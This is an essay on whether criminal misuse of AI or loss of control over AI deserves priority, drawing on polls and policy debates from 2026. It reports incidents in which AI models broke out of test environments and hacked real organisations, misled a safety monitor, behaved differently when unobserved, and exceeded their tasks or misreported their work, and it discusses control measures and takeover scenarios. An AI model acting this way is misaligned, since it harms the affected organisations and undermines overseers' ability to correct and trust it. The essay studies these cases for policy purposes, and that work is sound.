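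In this example, an open question shows which danger more people put first, and a rating shows which worries the average person more. A politician looking for committed supporters might care about the open answers, while one who wants to avoid offending anyone might prefer the ratings.

The surveys differ in other ways, so the form of the question may not explain everything. More than a year passed between the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, and AI changed a great deal in that time. But Clearer Thinking's ratings came only four months after Pew's survey and also put misuse, in the form of scams, well ahead, so time alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

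Clearer Thinking asked participants about their general concern before and after they read all 16 descriptions. Their concern did not increase, so the long list probably did not frighten them either.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The newest polls show strong support for human control of AI but give less evidence of how people rank it against stopping criminals. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that eight in ten American adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many want the government to protect workers.

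*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About half thought it was extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China. Human control matters more to the public than the race with China, but respondents could rate every goal as extremely important, so the 80% score for control doesn't mean they would choose it over everything else.

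CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. Slower development might give companies more time to improve both their safeguards against criminals and their control over the models, so support for it doesn't show which danger people had in mind.

Opinion may be starting to divide by party. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. The two surveys asked different questions, and Clearer Thinking's sample was small, so the partisan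 gap might not be new. Ortutay and Sanders still describe concern about the speed of AI development as bipartisan.

Americans don't seem to want AI companies to set their own safety rules. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for these companies. This doesn't directly measure trust, since people can support independent standards even for companies they trust, but it suggests that few would be satisfied with the companies' promises alone. The experts in the Delphi study also didn't want to rely on companies alone. They gave governments and regulators, along with the developers of general-purpose AI, the main responsibility for dealing with most of the risks.

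### What politicians stress

Several leading politicians have recently spoken more about losing control of AI than about criminals misusing it. On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The agreement he wants would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, which could help against misuse too.

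US Senator Bernie Sanders has focused on superintelligence, and introduced a bill in September to ban it. Newsweek reported that he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause. Banning superintelligence would do little to stop fraudsters from using today's chatbots, though a pause would slow improvements to their tools.

President Trump's tone on AI risk has changed. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". In these remarks, Trump does not clearly rank misuse against loss of control,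 and mostly weighs both against the danger of falling behind China.

Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. His opponents have gained little from this because few people thought either party was better on the issue. Even some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

Governments' actions give a different impression from politicians' speeches. Many of the best-known actions, such as the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the official tests of Kimi K3, have concerned computer attacks. Trump's administration had already suspended those two models for fear of misuse when he called the fear of extinction a hoax.

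## Arguments for putting misuse or loss of control first

A foundation with a fixed budget or a company with one safety team has to divide its resources between stopping criminal misuse of AI and keeping AI systems under human control. People who would put misuse first point to harm that has already happened. Others would put loss of control first because they think its worst outcome would be so much worse, and so hard to undo, that work to prevent it shouldn't wait until someone is harmed.

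### The case for misuse

Criminals already use AI to steal, and several people have used it while planning to kill. It is often unclear how much the AI helped, but these crimes have real victims, while nobody has yet attributed a death to an AI system that escaped its developer's control. Misuse is also easier to explain, because people have familiar motives such as money, revenge or attention. The expectation that an AI system will act against its makers depends on assumptions about how training shapes its goals, and researchers still disagree about those. The danger from misuse also grows with the number of users, even if the models never improve.

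Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, also argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that a few funders who care mainly about catastrophic and existential risk dominate charitable giving for AI safety. As a result, he says, influential people give most of their attention to the scenario in which a system escapes human control, and much less to fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. He objects that work on a hypothetical danger takes time away from harms that are "already killing people".

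Hadley's best example is a test that hardly anyone has run, in which a developer tries to strip the safeguards from its own open-weight model before release. Outsiders can do this to released models, and in one case they cut a large model's refusals to about 1% for less than $200. In July 2026 Hadley knew of no major developer that had run the test and published the result. He thinks a competent team could do the work in a few weeks. The test is worth running whatever one believes about extinction. But it costs so little that spending on other research can't explain why it hasn't been done, so the example is better evidence of neglect than of competition for funds.

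Hadley also calls existential scenarios very unlikely "on any honest reckoning", but gives no number. The experts in the Delphi study rated a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals almost as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks, although they were judging harm far short of extinction. Hadley's organisation would benefit if funders took his advice.

His sharper point is that if the companies believed their own warnings, they would stop or agree to slow down, and he saw them proposing neither. He concludes that either the risk is overstated or competition has overridden their judgement. Part of this was out of date within weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and on 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that thought extinction likely would do far more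 than delay briefly, so the suspicion about competition has held up better than the claim that companies would not slow down.

An older argument for putting misuse first is that loss of control is too distant to be urgent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to devote most of their effort to more urgent harms, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Fourteen months later, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that agents could perform some research tasks that take skilled researchers several days. One can still argue that fraud deserves more money than loss of control, but no longer on the grounds that there is plenty of time.

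### The case for loss of control

Barnett and Scher define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with humanity's interests, and they expect this would probably lead to human extinction. They write, "We see this as the *default* outcome of near-term ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

The argument for putting loss of control first has three main steps. First, leading companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and may succeed within years. Second, researchers barely understand how these systems work and have no reliable way to give them goals compatible with human survival. Third, if a system with the wrong goals is better than people at strategy, science and persuasion, people won't be able to correct it.

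The second step has the most evidence, since developers admit their methods are imperfect. The third is close to true by definition for a sufficiently capable system. The word "default" needs more support, because it assumes that companies will reach superintelligence before researchers learn to control it, and that a system with slightly wrong goals would try to disempower anyone. Many imperfect goals might lead only to poor work.

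Even someone who doubts that losing control of AI would cause human extinction might put it first, because an escaped system could be a more dangerous attacker than a criminal. A criminal usually has an older model or one with safeguards, and has to sleep, find money and avoid the police. A system that escaped from a frontier developer could be the most capable in existence, and it could run many copies of itself at once without any of them backing out from fear.

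Users' good intentions would not prevent loss of control. Police can arrest a fraudster and a bank can refuse to serve one, but if a hospital's honest staff give a misaligned agent control of their computers, there is no criminal to act against.

Most of the argument depends on permanence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

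- A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A permanent disaster can outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm even if it is unlikely. Suppose that misuse will kill 20,000 people a year for a century, or 2 million in all, and that loss of control might kill all 8 billion people alive. Expected deaths are equal if the chance of extinction is one in 4,000. Loss of control has four times the expected deaths of misuse if the chance is one in 1,000, but only 40% as many if it is one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a probability that finely, so two people who agree on the recorded facts can still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

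The worst misuse can also do permanent harm. A cult that released a sufficiently deadly engineered disease might kill billions. The permanence argument is therefore a reason to put the worst kinds of both dangers ahead of fraud, but not to put every problem of control ahead of every kind of misuse.

### The tests that reached real systems

Until the summer of 2026, people who put misuse first could fairly say that loss of control was a theory supported by laboratory demonstrations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the incident in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases, according to CNN and The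 Indian Express.

In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

| Model | What it did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | 15 real systems installed the package, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
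| An internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | It stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It did so after failing to abort its task |

All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking.

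In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted those statements too readily. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

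Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies of a model and no goals beyond the assigned exercise in the four cases.

The lack of concealment is only partly reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A model can also mislead its overseers without intending to. Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors to treat the environment as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident.

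The incidents are also weaker evidence for an AI takeover than the headlines suggested. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* suggested that the disclosure might have been partly marketing, and pointed out that neither company's models would have hacked anybody without prompting. The second point is true but incomplete, because testers had told the models to break into something, but not into a real security company. The marketing theory fits the July announcement better than the September one, in which Anthropic said that its first explanation had been too generous.

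On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, all the known incidents look like deviations. People contained them, and no reported loss comes near the level of a national emergency. But the incidents count against Brookings's claim that AI models "do not do anything unless they are told to by humans". The models were following an instruction, but they went well beyond what the people who gave it wanted.

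Better internet settings cannot prevent every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of its own Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but anyone planning to give an agent real authority would want a rate much closer to zero.

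The nonprofit METR is investigating the four incidents independently, with access to employees and confidential records. Its findings should be more reliable than a company's assessment of its own model.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) says the model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

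Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the shelved model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, though IANS notes that nobody has linked those cases to this model.

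Companies have often limited models because criminals might use them, but here a leading company, OpenAI, gave up a planned product because of how the model itself behaved. The faults were also commercial, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its orders and misreports its work. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as much as the public. If so, that should encourage people who worry about loss of control, because market pressure sometimes works in their favour. That pressure would stop helping if a model learned to behave well enough to satisfy customers and testers while remaining unreliable in rare, important cases.

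A company that shelves a model's release still has the model. According to Ray, Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after a release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter.

### Limits on users and limits on systems

The risk of misuse depends mainly on how many people can use a model, while the risk of loss of control depends mainly on how many developers build such systems and how much they let the systems do on their own. Restricting a model to vetted users excludes nearly all potential criminals, but it doesn't reduce the risk from copies the developer runs internally, which may have valuable access and fewer safeguards.

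OpenAI has built this difference into its policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At "High", the company must reduce the risks before it releases the model. At "Critical", it must also reduce them during development, even if it plans no release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

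The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will lose control of a system. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of seriously losing control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 10% a year with five developers and about 33% with 20. Publishing a model's weights also lets many more people modify the model and run it as an agent, so keeping the weights private helps somewhat against loss of control.

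Stix and colleagues advise developers to consider where they use a system, what it could affect from there and what permissions it has, and to give it no more access than the task requires. For example, an agent that sorts a hospital's appointments doesn't need to be able to send money. Limiting access would also reduce the damage if a criminal took over the agent, but it would do little about criminals who run their own agents.

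| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use a model | Large, until an equivalent model spreads | Small, because the developer still runs it |
| Ban criminals' accounts | Moderate | None |
| Give agents fewer permissions | Small, since criminals set their own | Large |
| Delay training of more capable models | Moderate, but existing models remain | Large if other developers do the same |
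| Protect the weights from theft | Large | Moderate, since fewer people can alter or run the model |

Barnett and Scher give an example in which a government's plans would depend on which risk it put first. They rate a single US government AI project as low risk for misuse but high risk for loss of control, because the government would be racing to build more capable systems. Someone concerned only with criminal misuse might welcome that project, but Barnett and Scher prefer a worldwide halt, which they rate as low risk for both.

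### Does one danger take attention from the other?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a harsher charge than Hadley does. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, he compares AI companies with the tobacco companies whose executives met in New York in 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking, and which responded by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them.

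He points to a March 2023 public letter in which some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in developing new models, and says none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in America. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

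The order of events fits the theory, but it would also fit if she had weakened the law because businesses complained about its cost. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers also raised the worry publicly in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Some of the people who take it most seriously want to shut down frontier development, which would not benefit the industry.

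An argument that benefits a company can still be true, so a better test is whether the company asks for rules that would burden it. Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents. These would cost OpenAI money, but a company can publicly support a law while privately bargaining over its details.

In the same announcement, Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one that would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. In this case, alarm about where AI was heading seems to have helped the defence against misuse, which suggests that fear of runaway AI need not crowd out work against criminals.

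Projects compete more clearly for money than for attention, since a foundation can't give the same dollar to two of them. Even so, much of the official effort already goes to misuse. Hadley notes that the US government's testing agreements with leading AI companies cover cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, but he objects that terrorism has no category of its own. If he is right, work on terrorism is losing out mostly to work on other kinds of misuse, and cutting research on loss of control might not help it at all.

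### What causes both dangers, and what helps with both

Companies that race each other have less time to test for misuse or loss of control. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI's safety rules allowed it to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lead another to weaken its protections against both criminals and misaligned systems.

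The events of August 2026 showed how awkward it can be to slow down first. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. TechSpot notes that the pause came just over a week after Senator Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down, so there was pressure to slow down as well as to continue.

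Weak computer security is another shared cause. If a laboratory's systems are badly isolated, a thief can break in and copy the weights, or a model can escape. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI more strictly separated its riskier work from the internet and its other networks. It designed the new controls so that a single failure would not let a model out, which also makes it harder for an outside hacker to get in.

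The remedies overlap as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one risk assessment process to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and tests. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A monitor like this could catch a dishonest employee using the model to steal data, and it can work whether the idea came from the employee or the model.

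OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is about four times the share Amodei gives for Anthropic's biological filters, though the two figures cover different kinds of work. A company racing against competitors has a strong reason to cut back on either safeguard.

Incident reports would help in much the same way. Lehane wants companies to notify an organisation promptly in writing if, during development or testing, their models get past its security and reach protected systems or data. The victim has to change its passwords and repair the damage whether a person or a model planned the break-in.

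A model can pass the tests for one danger and fail those for the other, though. Tests for misuse measure the most a model can do when it tries, while tests for misalignment are meant to show what it will do when it should hold back. That is harder to establish because tests can never cover every situation. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the target was real.

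### Obedience and refusal

Some measures against one danger make the other worse. To find out how much a model could help a hacker, a company switches off the model's safeguards and has it attack a target. All four of Anthropic's incidents came out of such tests, so research on misuse created an opportunity for loss of control. Better isolation would reduce this conflict, but it could also make the tests less realistic. American models' refusals, which are meant to stop hackers, also hindered Hugging Face's response to the breach by OpenAI's agents.

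The two priorities conflict most over obedience. Developers should train a model to follow instructions exactly and accept correction if the main fear is that it will ignore people, and to refuse harmful orders from anyone if the main fear is a criminal or a power-hungry owner. A perfectly obedient model would have stopped when told to in every one of the 2026 incidents, but it would also help a chief executive tamper with an army's software.

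A model that refuses requests on moral grounds relies on its own judgement, which may be wrong. Suppose engineers discover that a model wrongly treats a vaccine programme as dangerous, and try to retrain it. If its values include resisting people who would make it do harm, it may resist the engineers. Developers therefore have more reason to get a model's principles right the first time when those principles are strong, because mistakes may be harder to correct later.

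The most promising compromise would let a model refuse to take part in something but never resist by lying about it, sabotaging the work or preventing anyone from switching it off. In the vaccine example, the model would refuse to help and then let the engineers correct it. Many organisations expect roughly the same of a conscientious employee, who may resign but may not sabotage the organisation.

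But the owner could also take advantage of a model designed not to resist retraining. An executive whose model refused to help with a coup could retrain it until it agreed. The refusal would still delay the plot, and retraining might leave evidence, but that evidence is useful only if somebody else can see it. The compromise therefore depends on requiring several people, preferably including some outside the company, to approve changes to what a model refuses to do.

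### Coups and AI takeovers

Tom Davidson, who led the work on AI-enabled coups, thinks they are about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. He describes the two as unfolding in nearly the same way. AI systems become very capable, institutions such as armies come to rely on them, and the systems then seize power, either for themselves in a takeover or for a person in a coup.

A model that secretly works for the chief executive and one that secretly pursues its own goal could look identical to an auditor, because both would behave well in tests and wait for an opportunity. An audit that looks for hidden goals might find either. Davidson also lists openness about what models can do, monitoring of what they are doing, and security against insiders who might tamper with training, all of which help in both cases.

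He sees a political advantage in the overlap. Someone who finds misaligned AI far-fetched may still believe that a powerful person would abuse an obedient AI, so the danger of a coup might persuade people to slow AI development when warnings of an AI takeover would not. But warning of a coup could also have the opposite effect, because a president who fears that rivals will use AI to take power may put loyal allies in charge of it or rush to take power first.

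Some measures would still force a choice. Suppose a government gives 20 institutions their own copies of the strongest model, so that no one has sole use of it. Suppose also that this lowers the chance of a coup by five percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by one, because some institutions supervise their copies badly. The plan does more harm than good if a takeover would be ten times as bad as a coup, but it is clearly worthwhile if they would be equally bad. Davidson has argued that one person ruling the whole world might be even worse than an AI takeover, which would favour the plan further.

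Someone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust the systems almost completely, since most of the people who might otherwise supervise them would oppose the plot. If the systems only appeared loyal, they could keep the power they had seized on the plotter's behalf. This risk counts against the objection that a successful coup would make an AI takeover less likely by ending the domestic race to build AI. It also gives plotters a selfish reason to want AI under reliable control, as long as they are the ones who control it.
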